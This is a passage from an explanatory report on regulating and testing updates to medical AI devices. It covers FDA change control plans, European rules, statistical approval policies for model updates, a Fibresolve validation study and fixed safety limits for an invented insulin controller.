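The maker must also state whether a change will be the same everywhere. The FDA calls a change global if it applies to every device and local if it is tailored to one hospital or patient. For local changes, the plan should explain which conditions justify a difference. For example, the sepsis supplier might allow a lower alert threshold at hospitals where patients arrive later in their illness, and specify how it will measure late arrival.

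Local changes make published results harder to use. Two hospitals may both run version 4.2 of the sepsis alert, but with thresholds that give 80% sensitivity at one and 65% at the other. A hospital that reads a favourable study of version 4.2 needs to know the settings used in the study as well as the version number.

The plan should also state how often updates are expected. The FDA describes a range from updates made once a year or less often, which leave a device "primarily 'locked'", to continuous updates.

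### Version control and telling users

The FDA asks makers to give each plan a title and version number, which it then cites in the device's authorisation letter. A device should have only one authorised version of its plan at a time. The plan may change during the FDA's review. If the maker can't resolve the FDA's objections, it may withdraw the plan, and the FDA may still authorise the device. A buyer should therefore look for the plan in the letter rather than rely on a sales presentation that describes a plan "submitted to the FDA".

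According to Brown and Szewczyk, a device's maker must give each new version or model a new unique device identifier, a code that identifies the product. If the hospital stores this code with every alert, it can later work out which version scored a patient, even after several updates.

For a device with a plan, the FDA recommends labelling which states that the device uses machine learning and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. As the maker releases updates, the labelling should describe what changed and how, the data behind the change, and the device's current performance. The public summary of the authorisation should cover the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. The maker can leave out trade secrets, so a hospital may have to ask for the pass marks under a confidentiality agreement.

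None of this ensures that the hospital gets notice in time to act. The FDA lists updated instructions and a version history as examples of how a maker might inform users, and both can appear on the day of the update. A hospital that wants a month to test a new version on its own patients, or the right to refuse it, has to negotiate for that in the contract.

### Whether authorised plans allow continuous learning

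Plans are already in use for products as different as the insulin pump software SmartGuard and Fibresolve, which analyses lung scans. In 2024 the FDA wrote that most of the submissions it had reviewed that included plans were for devices based on machine learning.

In the webinar, the FDA's Nicholas Petrick said that the guidance does, in general, apply to devices that learn continuously. This means only that a maker may propose a plan that includes continuous learning. FDA staff named no authorised device that learns this way, and they strongly encouraged makers to discuss automatic changes with the agency before applying. The FDA also said that the guidance applies in general to generative AI, but gave no specific recommendations for testing it.

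A hospital can find out whether a particular product is allowed to learn continuously by reading its public summary. If the summary describes only retraining that the maker tests and releases, the plan does not allow continuous learning, even if the product is marketed that way.

### The position in Europe

European makers face two sets of rules. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a significant change can trigger a new assessment, which is carried out by an independent organisation called a notified body, except for devices in the lowest risk class. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, a category that includes most AI devices that a notified body must assess.

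Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. A change is not a substantial modification if the maker determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The exception is similar to the American plan, but it applies only to the AI Act. Freyer and colleagues point out that an integrated assessment does not remove the need to satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law. A retrained sepsis model could therefore qualify for the exception and still need a new assessment as a medical device.

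Article 15 of the AI Act requires makers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Section 515C has no direct counterpart to this duty. The sepsis alert could create such a feedback loop. Suppose it correctly flags 160 patients who are developing sepsis, and doctors treat 40 of them so early that they never meet the formal definition. The records will show 120 true alerts and 40 apparent false alarms. A model retrained on those records will learn not to flag patients like those 40. To prevent this, the supplier could record early treatment and keep those patients out of the group labelled "no sepsis".

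These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk requirements for devices to August 2028. The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to adopt further legislation, due by 2 August 2027, that limits AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. A hospital that signs a three-year contract now should expect the rules to change before the contract ends.

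In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the Medical Device Regulation that would introduce predetermined change control plans into device law itself. Freyer and colleagues describe the law as of 26 August 2026, when the reform was still a proposal and a committee of the European Parliament had suggested amendments. Until it passes, a European buyer can't assume that an update covered by an American plan is exempt from a new assessment in Europe.

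The UK device regulator, the MHRA, published guiding principles for these plans with the FDA and Health Canada in October 2023. Under these principles, plans should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and designed for the whole life of the product. The principles are advice to manufacturers and do not in themselves exempt an update from UK device rules.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

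The main objection to these plans is that they cover only changes the maker can anticipate. Freyer and colleagues argue that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate them, and that experience in the United States shows how much a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. One of the paper's writers works for Philips, which sells medical devices and would gain from easier updates, but the objection is still reasonable.

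A regulator has to judge a planned change before it exists, and can do so only if the maker specifies the change and a test for it. For a similar reason, the FDA keeps most changes of indication out of plans, because it would find it hard to determine in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective. A change outside the plan is still possible, but it takes longer because the maker has to submit it.

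A plan can also cover the response to an event without predicting the event. Suppose a new virus fills the invented hospital with patients whose blood results resemble sepsis. If the plan allows retraining whenever false alarms exceed a set level, provided the retrained model meets the usual pass marks, the supplier can retrain it without a new submission. If the best response is to add virus test results as a new input, the plan probably doesn't cover it, and the hospital will have to keep using the old model while the FDA reviews the new one.

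The objection has limited force for a product with scheduled retraining, because the supplier knows in advance what kind of change it will make. It is much stronger for a system that searches databases which other people update, one of Freyer and colleagues' examples. It also applies to a product built on another company's foundation model, because the device maker can't describe an update that the other company hasn't announced. The device maker can, however, keep using a fixed version for as long as that company offers one.

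Freyer and colleagues want the European authorities to define what evidence and monitoring a change outside a plan would need, and what should trigger a new assessment. The proposed reform also includes regulatory sandboxes, in which makers and regulators test a new approach together for a limited time. A sandbox could produce evidence about a system that learns without fixed limits, but it does not let the maker sell that system widely.

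### Software outside device regulation

A hospital can't rely on an authorised plan if its software is not legally a device. Section 520(o) of the US device statute exempts some decision-support tools. To qualify, the software must display or analyse medical information, support or make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.

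A sepsis alert is a difficult case for this exclusion because a nurse who must act within minutes has little time to review how a model reached its score. The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support included, among its examples of devices, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alert. The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026, so a supplier that claims its alert is exempt should be able to explain in writing how the alert meets each condition in the current version.

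An update can also turn exempt software into a device. If the supplier of an exempt tool adds ECG traces to its inputs, the tool no longer meets the exemption's condition on signals. The hospital would then be using an unauthorised device, perhaps without knowing that anything had changed.

In Europe, a partial exemption lets hospitals use software they build themselves without the usual conformity assessment, if no equivalent product is on the market and they don't sell the software. The proposed reform would let them share the software with other hospitals in some circumstances and keep using it for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. Freyer and colleagues warn that a company could use this route to supply software under a hospital's responsibility, without a conformity assessment of its own.

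If a system is not regulated as a medical device, no outside body has reviewed the planned changes or the standards they must meet, and the supplier can retrain the model whenever its contract allows. The only protections left are general law, the contract and the hospital's own checks. Those checks are often weak because most developers and hospitals have no committee to assess AI, as Solaiman reports in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025). A hospital can still ask the supplier for the contents of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP): a list of planned changes, the test each must pass, and an assessment of their combined effect. A supplier that retrains its model responsibly should already have most of this.

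## Testing an update before release

A change control plan specifies the test that each update must pass, and a guarantee about the updated system is only as reliable as that test. To run a sound test, the supplier sets aside patient records, chooses an earlier version for comparison, sets the largest loss of performance it will accept and checks performance in the patient groups that matter. If the supplier then decides to release the update, it does so in stages. Much of the difficulty comes from repeated updates, because a test that works well for one update can allow performance to decline over a dozen.

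### Separate test data

The supplier of the hypothetical sepsis alert will probably train many candidates before it proposes one. Suppose it trains 20, none of them truly better than the current version, and scores them all on the same 200 patients with sepsis. If each candidate gives a different result from the current version for 5% of those patients, and the differences are random, the best of the 20 will look about three percentage points more sensitive by chance. To find out whether a gain is real, the supplier needs to test the chosen candidate on patients whose records played no part in choosing it.

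Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often gains seen during development are false, using several collections of datasets and final test records set aside from the start. If a developer accepted every update that scored higher during development, 12.5% to 25.6% of them, depending on the collection, would be no better than the model they replaced. Small gains were the least reliable. Among updates that gained half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that gained more than two points.

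Sunaryono proposes a stricter rule that needs no new records. The developer splits the existing records into three parts, picks the best candidate update using two parts and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The update passes only if the lower end of the estimated range for its gain exceeds a minimum set in advance. On 12 clinical tasks, this rule cut the share of false improvements from 20.0% to zero. The evidence is early, since the paper is a single-author preprint and the clinical tasks used old records from six sources. The reduction was also not statistically clear when the analysis treated each source, rather than each task, as one observation.

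Less obvious mistakes can also make an update look better in testing than it is. A patient admitted three times might appear in both the training and test records. Or a test record might include an antibiotic order that a doctor wrote after diagnosing sepsis, which reveals the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

### Comparator and margin

The supplier should run the update and the comparator on the same patients. Only the patients for whom the two versions give different results then affect the comparison:

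change in sensitivity = (cases only the update flags − cases only the comparator flags) / all cases

Suppose the update flags 8 of 400 patients with sepsis whom the old version missed, and misses 12 whom the old version flagged. Sensitivity has fallen by 4 in 400, or one percentage point. The true loss could be larger, with a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of about 2.8 points.

Whether the update passes depends on the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance the test allows. With a margin of three points, this update passes. If the supplier had found the same proportions in only 200 patients, the limit would have been about 3.6 points and the update would have failed. An update that is no worse than the current version can therefore fail if the supplier tests too few patients.

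Clinicians should set the margin according to the harm they would accept. At the invented hospital, which has 200 sepsis cases a month, a loss of three points would mean six more missed cases a month, and a loss of ten points would mean 20. The supplier has a reason to want a wider margin, because the test then needs fewer patients. If the two versions are equally good and differ on 5% of cases, the supplier needs about 340 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of passing with a three-point margin, but only about 30 with a ten-point margin. Testing the two versions on separate groups of patients would take about 2,200 sepsis cases per version for a three-point margin.

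Comparing versions on the same patients can also save reviewers work. Sunaryono describes a recent method in which reviewers establish the correct answer only where the two versions differ. If the versions differed on 5% of 4,000 admissions, reviewers could find out which made more errors by checking those 200 records.

### Patient groups

The supplier also has to test the update in particular patient groups, but if it tests every group separately, an update that is equally good for all of them can still fail some of the checks. Suppose the supplier checks ten groups, and such an update has an 80% chance of passing each check. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

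The supplier could instead block an update only when a group shows a statistically significant loss. This is too lenient for small groups. If the update missed 4 of 20 patients whom the old version had flagged, and found nobody new, the loss would be 20 percentage points but would not be significant at the 5% level.

As a practical compromise, the supplier can name a few important patient groups in advance, combine their cases from several hospitals, and allow a somewhat wider margin for performance loss in each group. If the update appears to perform much worse in any other group, the supplier can read the individual records before deciding whether to release it.

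### Bio-creep

Suppose a sepsis model starts with a sensitivity of 85%, and each of five updates lowers its true sensitivity by two percentage points. The supplier compares each update with the previous version and uses a margin of three points.

| Version | True sensitivity | Loss against previous version | Loss against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 83% | 2 points | 2 points |
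| Update 2 | 81% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Update 3 | 79% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Update 4 | 77% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Update 5 | 75% | 2 points | 10 points |

Each update is within the margin, so all five can pass even if the supplier tests each one honestly and on plenty of patients. Statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where researchers may compare each new drug with the last one accepted instead of with the original.

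Comparing every update with a fixed reference solves this problem. With a reference of 85% and the same margin, the lowest acceptable sensitivity is 82%, and the second update already falls below it. If patients or clinical practice may have changed, the supplier should rerun the original version on current patients, as in the disputed month described earlier.

If the supplier compares each update only with the original version, later improvements can be lost. For example, if earlier updates raised sensitivity from 85% to 92%, a new one could lower it to 83% and still pass a test that allows a two-point drop from the original. The supplier should therefore compare each update with both the original and the best version so far.

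### Twelve tests in three years

A test can also pass a bad update by chance. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing an update whose true loss is beyond the margin. A supplier that retrains its model every quarter will run 12 tests during a three-year contract. If all 12 updates are bad and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46, or 46%.

Few suppliers would propose 12 bad updates in a row. With three bad ones among the 12, the chance is still 14%.

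The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests, so that each has a 0.42% chance of passing a bad update. This keeps the chance of approving any bad update below 5% over the whole contract, but the tests need more patients. In the earlier example with a three-point margin, each test would need about 670 sepsis cases instead of about 340.

### Approval policies that limit errors

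In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) looked for rules that control both bio-creep and chance errors without blocking too many good updates. They treat approval as online hypothesis testing, in which hypotheses keep arriving and the tester must decide on each one without knowing what comes next. They assume an update is unacceptable until the maker has enough evidence to reject that assumption. An acceptable update must be within the margin on every measure and better on at least one.

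Simulations compared several policies. Each scenario was run 50 times, with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end of each of two scenarios.

| Policy | Comparator for each update | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None; the original stays in use | 78.8% | 69.7% |
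| Reset | Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Bad Approval Count | All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios | All approved versions | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first scenario, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losing measure alternating from one update to the next. Under the Reset policy, the maker approved about nine updates and ended with a model roughly seven points worse on both measures. In the second scenario, Baseline was the weakest of the four policies that tested updates, because a poor update could erase earlier gains and still pass a comparison with the original model.

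The last two policies in the table come with guarantees. One limits the Bad Approval Count, which is the number of bad approvals within a set period. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. The policy keeps the expected count below a limit, which was 0.2 over 15 rounds in the simulations, so the chance of any bad approval in that period is at most 20%. Each test uses up part of the limit, and that part becomes available again once the test is far enough in the past. The maker compares an update with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure, so the extra comparisons don't use up more of the limit.

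The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios allow more errors when a maker delivers real improvements. A benchmark is an approved version that tested better than the previous benchmark. One ratio divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, and the other divides the number of wrongly named benchmarks by the same total. If the ratios divided by approvals instead, a maker could inflate that number by repeatedly switching between two equivalent versions. The guarantee limits the expected number of errors relative to the expected number of benchmarks, so one maker's record could exceed that limit.

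A cautious approval policy delays improvements when most updates are good. In another scenario, the maker retrained a weak first model on a growing set of records. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under the Bad Approval Count policy and 92.2% when every update went straight into use, although sensitivity ended at about 95% in both cases.

The guarantees also assume that the patient population and the data source stay the same, and that the maker has representative new patients with correct diagnoses for each test. They cover predictions, not treatments, so they would not apply directly to the insulin controller. When the simulation changed which version was better between periods, the Bad Approval Count policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the unchanged original. Feng and colleagues also found that no policy could control errors indefinitely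 without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. A hospital could schedule that review before it renews the contract.

### Using the same test patients again

If a supplier tests every update on the same patients, its developers learn something about those patients from each result. After several rounds, an update may work better on them than on other patients. Suppliers may still want to reuse test patients because new ones are expensive when the condition is rare or the diagnosis needs expert review.

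Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this problem by telling the developer only whether each update passed. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the FDA. Each test has only two possible results, so there is one possible first update, two possible second updates (one after a pass and one after a failure), four possible third updates, and so on. Twelve updates give 2¹² − 1, or 4,095, possible tests. Dividing a 5% error allowance equally among them leaves about 0.001% for each, and few good updates could pass such a strict test.

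Feng and colleagues make the correction less severe in two ways. When an update passes, its share of the error allowance moves to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive versions, whose test errors therefore tend to coincide. In one variant, the developer describes a hypothetical series of updates in advance, and the correction is milder the more closely the real updates resemble it. Feng and colleagues report that their procedures controlled errors and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

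The guarantee limits the chance of approving even one unacceptable update, provided the test patients are a random sample of the target population. If a hospital's patients have changed since the supplier collected the test set, the result still describes the earlier population. The supplier also has to hide the detailed results from its developers, which is hard for a small company where the same people build and test the model.

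A different solution is to generate new test data for every version. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) does this for software that runs statistical analyses, such as studies of whether two drug products are equivalent. The tester freezes each proposed version and runs it on newly simulated data in which the products are not equivalent, so any finding of equivalence is an error. The chance of ever releasing a version with too high an error rate stays below a preset limit, no matter how many updates follow or who proposes them.

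The method depends on a realistic simulation. A supplier would struggle to simulate the patients, records and working habits of a hospital ward well enough to test a sepsis alert this way. Simulated patients are a more plausible option for the insulin controller, but the guarantee would still cover only the conditions in the simulation.

### When patients or practice change

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses the case that the 2019 policies handled badly. Its method, learning-to-approve, runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving nothing to approving every update immediately. As outcomes arrive, the method gives more weight to the strategies with better results when choosing which versions to use. The system can also abstain, giving no prediction and leaving the patient to clinicians or further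 tests. Each abstention carries a fixed penalty, and the system abstains more often when its recent predictions have been poor.

The guarantee limits the average loss (a penalty for inaccurate predictions) over the whole period to the penalty for abstaining plus a margin. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the penalty for abstaining, so the limit was fairly loose. The guarantee holds only if the patient population changes by no more than a known amount between periods and the maker knows the true outcome for a representative group of patients each time. It covers a single measure of performance, so a maker could not use it to control sensitivity and specificity separately.

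In four simulated scenarios with 50 rounds each, no fixed strategy was best in all of them. Repeated statistical tests worked well with a stable population but poorly when the population changed after each approval. Learning-to-approve, which selected from 12 strategies, matched or beat the best fixed strategy in each scenario.

The results on hospital data were less striking. Feng used records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients from 2009 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital, and simulated a developer who retrained the model every quarter. The loss of the locked model rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Learning-to-approve kept the average loss at about 0.08, but approving every update without a test did slightly better, at 0.075. This is good evidence for retraining at that hospital, but weaker evidence that learning-to-approve protects against bad updates, because the retrained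 versions were mostly good.

If the sepsis alert abstained, some patients would get no score, so a supplier using this method would also have to promise to score a minimum share of patients.

### Continuous recalibration

A more limited kind of update leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities. If the sepsis alert predicts an average risk of 8% and only 5% of patients develop sepsis, a simple formula can lower the predictions:

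corrected risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × score)))

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for adjusting a and b as outcomes become known. The method starts with values estimated from an initial group of patients, and a measure of their uncertainty, and revises the values using Bayes' theorem. A second version allows for the best values changing over time. The formula can also combine the original model's score with that of a continually retrained model.

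The guarantees use two measures. Type I regret is the increase in average loss compared with leaving the original model unchanged. Type II regret is the shortfall against the best series of corrections that anyone could have chosen with hindsight. For the simpler version of the method, the limit on Type I regret shrinks in line with

(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d),

where d is the number of values the formula adjusts and T is the number of patients. With two values, going from 500 to 5,000 patients reduces this expression about sevenfold. With 500 patients, going from two values to 20 makes it about six times larger, so the guarantee is useful mainly for simple corrections.

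The limit holds however the patient population changes, as long as the outcomes are correct and the formula can return to the original model's predictions. The first condition is hard to meet for a sepsis alert because of the feedback loop described earlier, in which early treatment prevents the outcome the alert predicted.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, using 108,002 admissions to UCSF Health in San Francisco from 2012 to 2020. They set the method so that its average loss could exceed the locked model's by no more than 5% of that model's initial loss. On a calibration index where zero is ideal, the locked model averaged 1.526, the simpler version 0.693 and the version that allows for change 0.450. Recalibration hardly affected how well the model ranked patients, with an AUROC of 0.907 compared with 0.904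 for the locked model. Combining the original with a retrained model raised the AUROC to 0.925. The retrained model alone reached 0.924, but it was less well calibrated and had no guarantee.

The guarantee covers average performance over the whole period, not performance at every point in time or in every patient group. Hospitals should be wary of any average promised over a long period, because an alert with a sensitivity of 82% for eleven months and 58% in the twelfth still averages 80% for the year. In a simulation with two patient groups, applying the same correction to everyone left the smaller group less well calibrated, with a calibration index of 0.590 compared with 0.176 for the larger group. To guarantee performance in each group, the maker would need a separate correction for each.

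### Fibresolve version 2

Fibresolve has an authorised change control plan, and its maker tested an update to it. The product helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only CT scans, while version 2 adds a second image model and takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath).

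*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra et al., 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

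With a margin of minus ten points, version 2 passed easily on both measures. The improvement was small, with three more cases found and three fewer false positives. The versions gave different results for only ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. On the thin-slice scans the maker intends the software for, version 2 found 23 of 40 cases and version 1 found 22. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the gains modest and not statistically significant, but also write of "better diagnostic assessments for patients".

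Ten points is a wide margin for a test with a sensitivity of 41%. A version with a sensitivity of 31% would find about a quarter fewer cases than version 1 and still just reach the limit. The maker set the margin in advance, based on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. With this method, a smaller original study makes the test easier to pass, because fewer patients give a wider interval and therefore a wider margin. Version 2 would also have passed with a margin of two points, but the wide margin could matter for a weaker version 3.

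The plan also required version 2 to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. These targets limit how far a series of updates could lower performance, but the sensitivity target is well below version 1's sensitivity.

Results from the same 300 patients had supported the authorisation of version 1. None of these patients was in the training data, but the developers could have known how version 1 performed on them when they designed version 2. Reusing the group once probably adds little bias, but the risk would grow if versions 3 and 4 were also tested on it. The records came from only two US centres and date from 2005 to 2018, so they may not represent a hospital's current patients and scanners.

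The paper lists IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, among its authors' affiliations. This is normal for a test under a change control plan, because the maker has to carry it out, but a hospital should not treat the result as independent confirmation. The authors offer the model's outputs on reasonable request, so a prospective buyer could have its own statistician check the comparison.

Version 2 needs a lung function result, so the software used version 1 for the 29 patients who didn't have one. This lets every patient get a result from the software, but the maker has to maintain and monitor two versions. Only eight of those 29 patients had IPF, too few to judge how well the arrangement works. A hospital that seldom measures lung function before a scan would be using version 1 for most patients, even if it had bought version 2.

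### Staged release

A test on stored records can miss faults that appear only in live use, such as a laboratory result that arrives in the wrong unit. The supplier can limit the harm by releasing an update at one hospital first, then at a few more, then everywhere. The supplier may find some of these faults even earlier with a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the output.

Suppose the sepsis supplier installs the update at one hospital, then at three more, then at the remaining eight. Missing scores or a sudden doubling of alerts will show up within a day. A fall in sensitivity takes weeks to detect, so the first stage has to last at least that long.

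The supplier should also decide in advance what will stop the release. One possible rule is to pause if the update flags fewer than 150 of the first 200 patients with sepsis. If sensitivity is still 80%, the chance of an unnecessary pause is about 3%. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the chance of a pause is about 93%, but if it has fallen only to 77%, the chance is less than one in four. The first stage can therefore catch a serious fault, but to find a small loss, the supplier needs cases from several hospitals or a comparison with the old version running in the background.

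If the first hospital is a large teaching hospital with complete records and an experienced project team, an update may work there but fail at a smaller hospital. It is better to include a site with older equipment or less complete data before the final stage.

Learning-to-approve offers a more gradual alternative, which Feng calls "soft" approval. Each patient's prediction is a weighted average of the versions' predictions, and a new version's weight can grow as evidence accumulates. Feng compares this to clinical trials that assign more patients to the treatments with better results so far. Because the prediction no longer comes from a single version, hospitals have more difficulty investigating errors and defining a rollback.

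In a staged release, the maker of the insulin controller would give a new tuning rule to a small group of wearers first, instead of to one hospital. The controller has already learned settings for each wearer, and the new rule may use them differently. The maker should therefore save a copy of each wearer's settings before the update, so that a rollback can restore them together with the old rule.

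## Keeping automatic treatment within safe limits

A nurse or doctor decides how to respond to each sepsis alert, but the hypothetical insulin controller acts by itself, up to 288 times a day if it adjusts the dose every five minutes. The maker can't test each wearer's learned settings in advance, and a bad setting can do harm before anyone notices it. The wearer's safety therefore depends partly on limits that stay the same whatever the controller learns.

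### The closed loop

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a non-binding guidance, covers devices that automatically adjust treatment based on measurements from the body. Examples include anaesthesia machines, ventilators that set oxygen levels, and insulin systems. Each has a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which delivers the treatment. The patient is part of the loop because the treatment changes what the sensor measures next.

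In the invented controller, the sensor measures glucose, the algorithm calculates a dose and the pump delivers it. One part of the calculation is

correction dose = (glucose − target) / insulin sensitivity

where insulin sensitivity is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin causes. Suppose glucose is 210 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre, the usual American unit), the target is 110 and the sensitivity is 50. The dose is then 2 units. If the controller later revises its estimate of the sensitivity to 40, the same reading leads to a dose of 2.5 units. Adaptation changes the estimate and leaves the sensor and pump as they were. If the true sensitivity is still 50, the larger dose will take glucose down to 85 instead of 110.

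The loop corrects some of its own errors, because the algorithm gives less insulin as glucose falls. But insulin acts over several hours, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The controller adjusts doses within minutes but adapts its settings over days or weeks, so a wrong setting affects every dose until the controller relearns it or someone resets it.

### A limit that does not learn

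A supervisory layer is separate software, sometimes on its own processor, that checks every command before the pump carries it out. In the invented controller, it enforces a fixed cap of 2.0 units an hour on automatic background insulin. A clinician chose this cap for the wearer, and only a clinician can change it. The learning algorithm has its own cap, currently 2.5 units an hour, which it adjusts to the wearer's recent needs.

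One evening the algorithm calculates a rate of 3.0 units an hour:

| Step | Rate (units an hour) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's calculation | 3.0 | Above both caps |
| Learned cap | 2.5 | The algorithm lowers its own command |
| Fixed cap | 2.0 | The supervisory layer lowers the command again |
| Pump | 2.0 | The wearer gets about 0.17 units every five minutes |

The device logs all these figures. It doesn't need to sound an alarm for one brief reduction, since people learn to ignore frequent alarms. If delivery stays at the cap for 30 minutes and glucose is still above target, the device should alert the wearer that insulin delivery is at its maximum and that they should check their glucose and the pump. The FDA recommends warning users in this situation. If a command of 3.0 reached the supervisory layer, it would mean the learned cap had failed, so the device should immediately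 sound an alarm and leave automatic mode.

The algorithm must also receive the dose the pump delivered, which was only 2.0 units. Suppose glucose falls by 100 mg/dL after that hour. In a simplified calculation, each unit lowered glucose by 50 mg/dL. If the algorithm used 3.0 units instead, it would calculate a drop of about 33 mg/dL per unit, and its next correction doses would be 50% too large.

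The learned cap can't serve as the independent limit, because the fault that produces a bad dose can also raise the cap. Suppose the cap is twice the wearer's average rate over the past two weeks. The wearer needs 1.0 unit an hour on average, so the cap starts at 2.0. If a small leak then loses a fifth of the insulin, the algorithm has to command 1.25 units an hour to get the same effect, and the cap rises to 2.5. When the wearer replaces the leaking part, all the insulin arrives again, but the doses and the learned cap are still too high, while the fixed cap is still 2.0.

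The fixed cap also simplifies the safety case, the maker's documented argument that the device is safe enough. The maker can test the supervisory layer by sending it every kind of command, including absurd ones, without knowing what any wearer's controller has learned. The claim that automatic background insulin will not exceed 2.0 units an hour is therefore as well supported in the third year of use as on the first day. It still depends on the pump's accuracy. If the pump can deliver up to 5% more than commanded, the real maximum is 2.1 units an hour.

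A cap can do harm when the wearer really needs more insulin. If a fever raises the need to 3.0 units an hour, the wearer will be 4 units short after four hours, and glucose will be about 200 mg/dL higher than it should be. The wearer therefore needs a prompt alarm and a quick way to get more insulin.

### Variation between and within patients

The FDA recommends that makers establish how much response to a treatment varies between patients, and within one patient over time, under both normal and worst-case conditions. Insulin needs vary widely between people. Medtronic's SmartGuard is for people who use from 8 to 250 units a day, according to the FDA's clearance summary. A cap of 2.0 units an hour would be six times the average rate of someone using 8 units a day, but less than a fifth of the average rate of someone using 250. Even a fixed limit therefore has to be set for each wearer.

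A person's treatment needs can change with illness, other drugs, meals and daily rhythms. A controller that learns over two weeks can follow a gradual change but will lag behind a sudden one. If a short course of steroids raises a person's insulin needs, the controller may finish adjusting just as the course ends, and its doses will then be too large.

The FDA suggests that makers check whether a device meets its specifications across all combinations of its adjustable settings. Applying the same check to learned settings is practical only if they have limits, because otherwise there is no highest value to test. Suppose the controller learns five settings, and the maker tests each at its lowest, middle and highest permitted value. That gives 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Testing each combination on 100 simulated patients takes 24,300 runs, which a computer can do. A fault could still occur at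 a value between those tested.

### Entering and leaving automatic mode

Entrance criteria are the information a device must have before automatic treatment starts. Suppose the wearer has injected 2 units of insulin with a pen and then switches the controller on while glucose is still 210. The injection alone will bring glucose down to 110. If the controller has no record of the injection, it will give another 2 units, enough to cause a life-threatening fall. The FDA recommends that a device returning to automatic mode prompt the user to report any treatment given by hand in the meantime.

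Exit criteria are the information the device gives the user when an automatic mode ends. A person taking over from the hypothetical insulin controller needs to know the latest glucose reading, how much insulin is still active, and why the automatic mode stopped.

Mode confusion occurs when the user is wrong about which mode the device is in. A wearer who believes the controller is still correcting high glucose may ignore a reading of 250 mg/dL that needs a manual dose. The FDA recommends that the display show the current mode and any change of mode, and that manufacturers confirm that users understand how the system enters and leaves each mode.

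### Fallback modes

A fallback mode is the state a device enters when a detected fault stops its automatic operation. Choosing a safe one can be hard because stopping many treatments is also dangerous. Suppose the hypothetical controller loses its sensor signal for six hours while the wearer sleeps. The wearer needs 1.0 unit an hour, but the controller was delivering 2.0 units an hour after a late meal.

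| Fallback | Insulin over six hours | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the last rate | 12 units | 6 units too much |
| Stop delivery | None | 6 units too little |
| Use a preset rate of 0.9 units an hour | 5.4 units | 0.6 units too little |

A preset rate is the safest fallback for automatic treatment. In a similar example from the FDA, a drug-delivery device whose sensor is disconnected continues at a predetermined level and notifies the user. For an adaptive controller, a clinician should set that level. If the device took it from recently learned settings, the same error could affect both the automatic mode and its fallback.

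The FDA also recommends that makers consider how long a user will take to react, and check that users can do what the fallback requires. A fallback that depends on a sleeping person pressing a button within ten minutes would probably fail this check.

### Other safety features in the guidance

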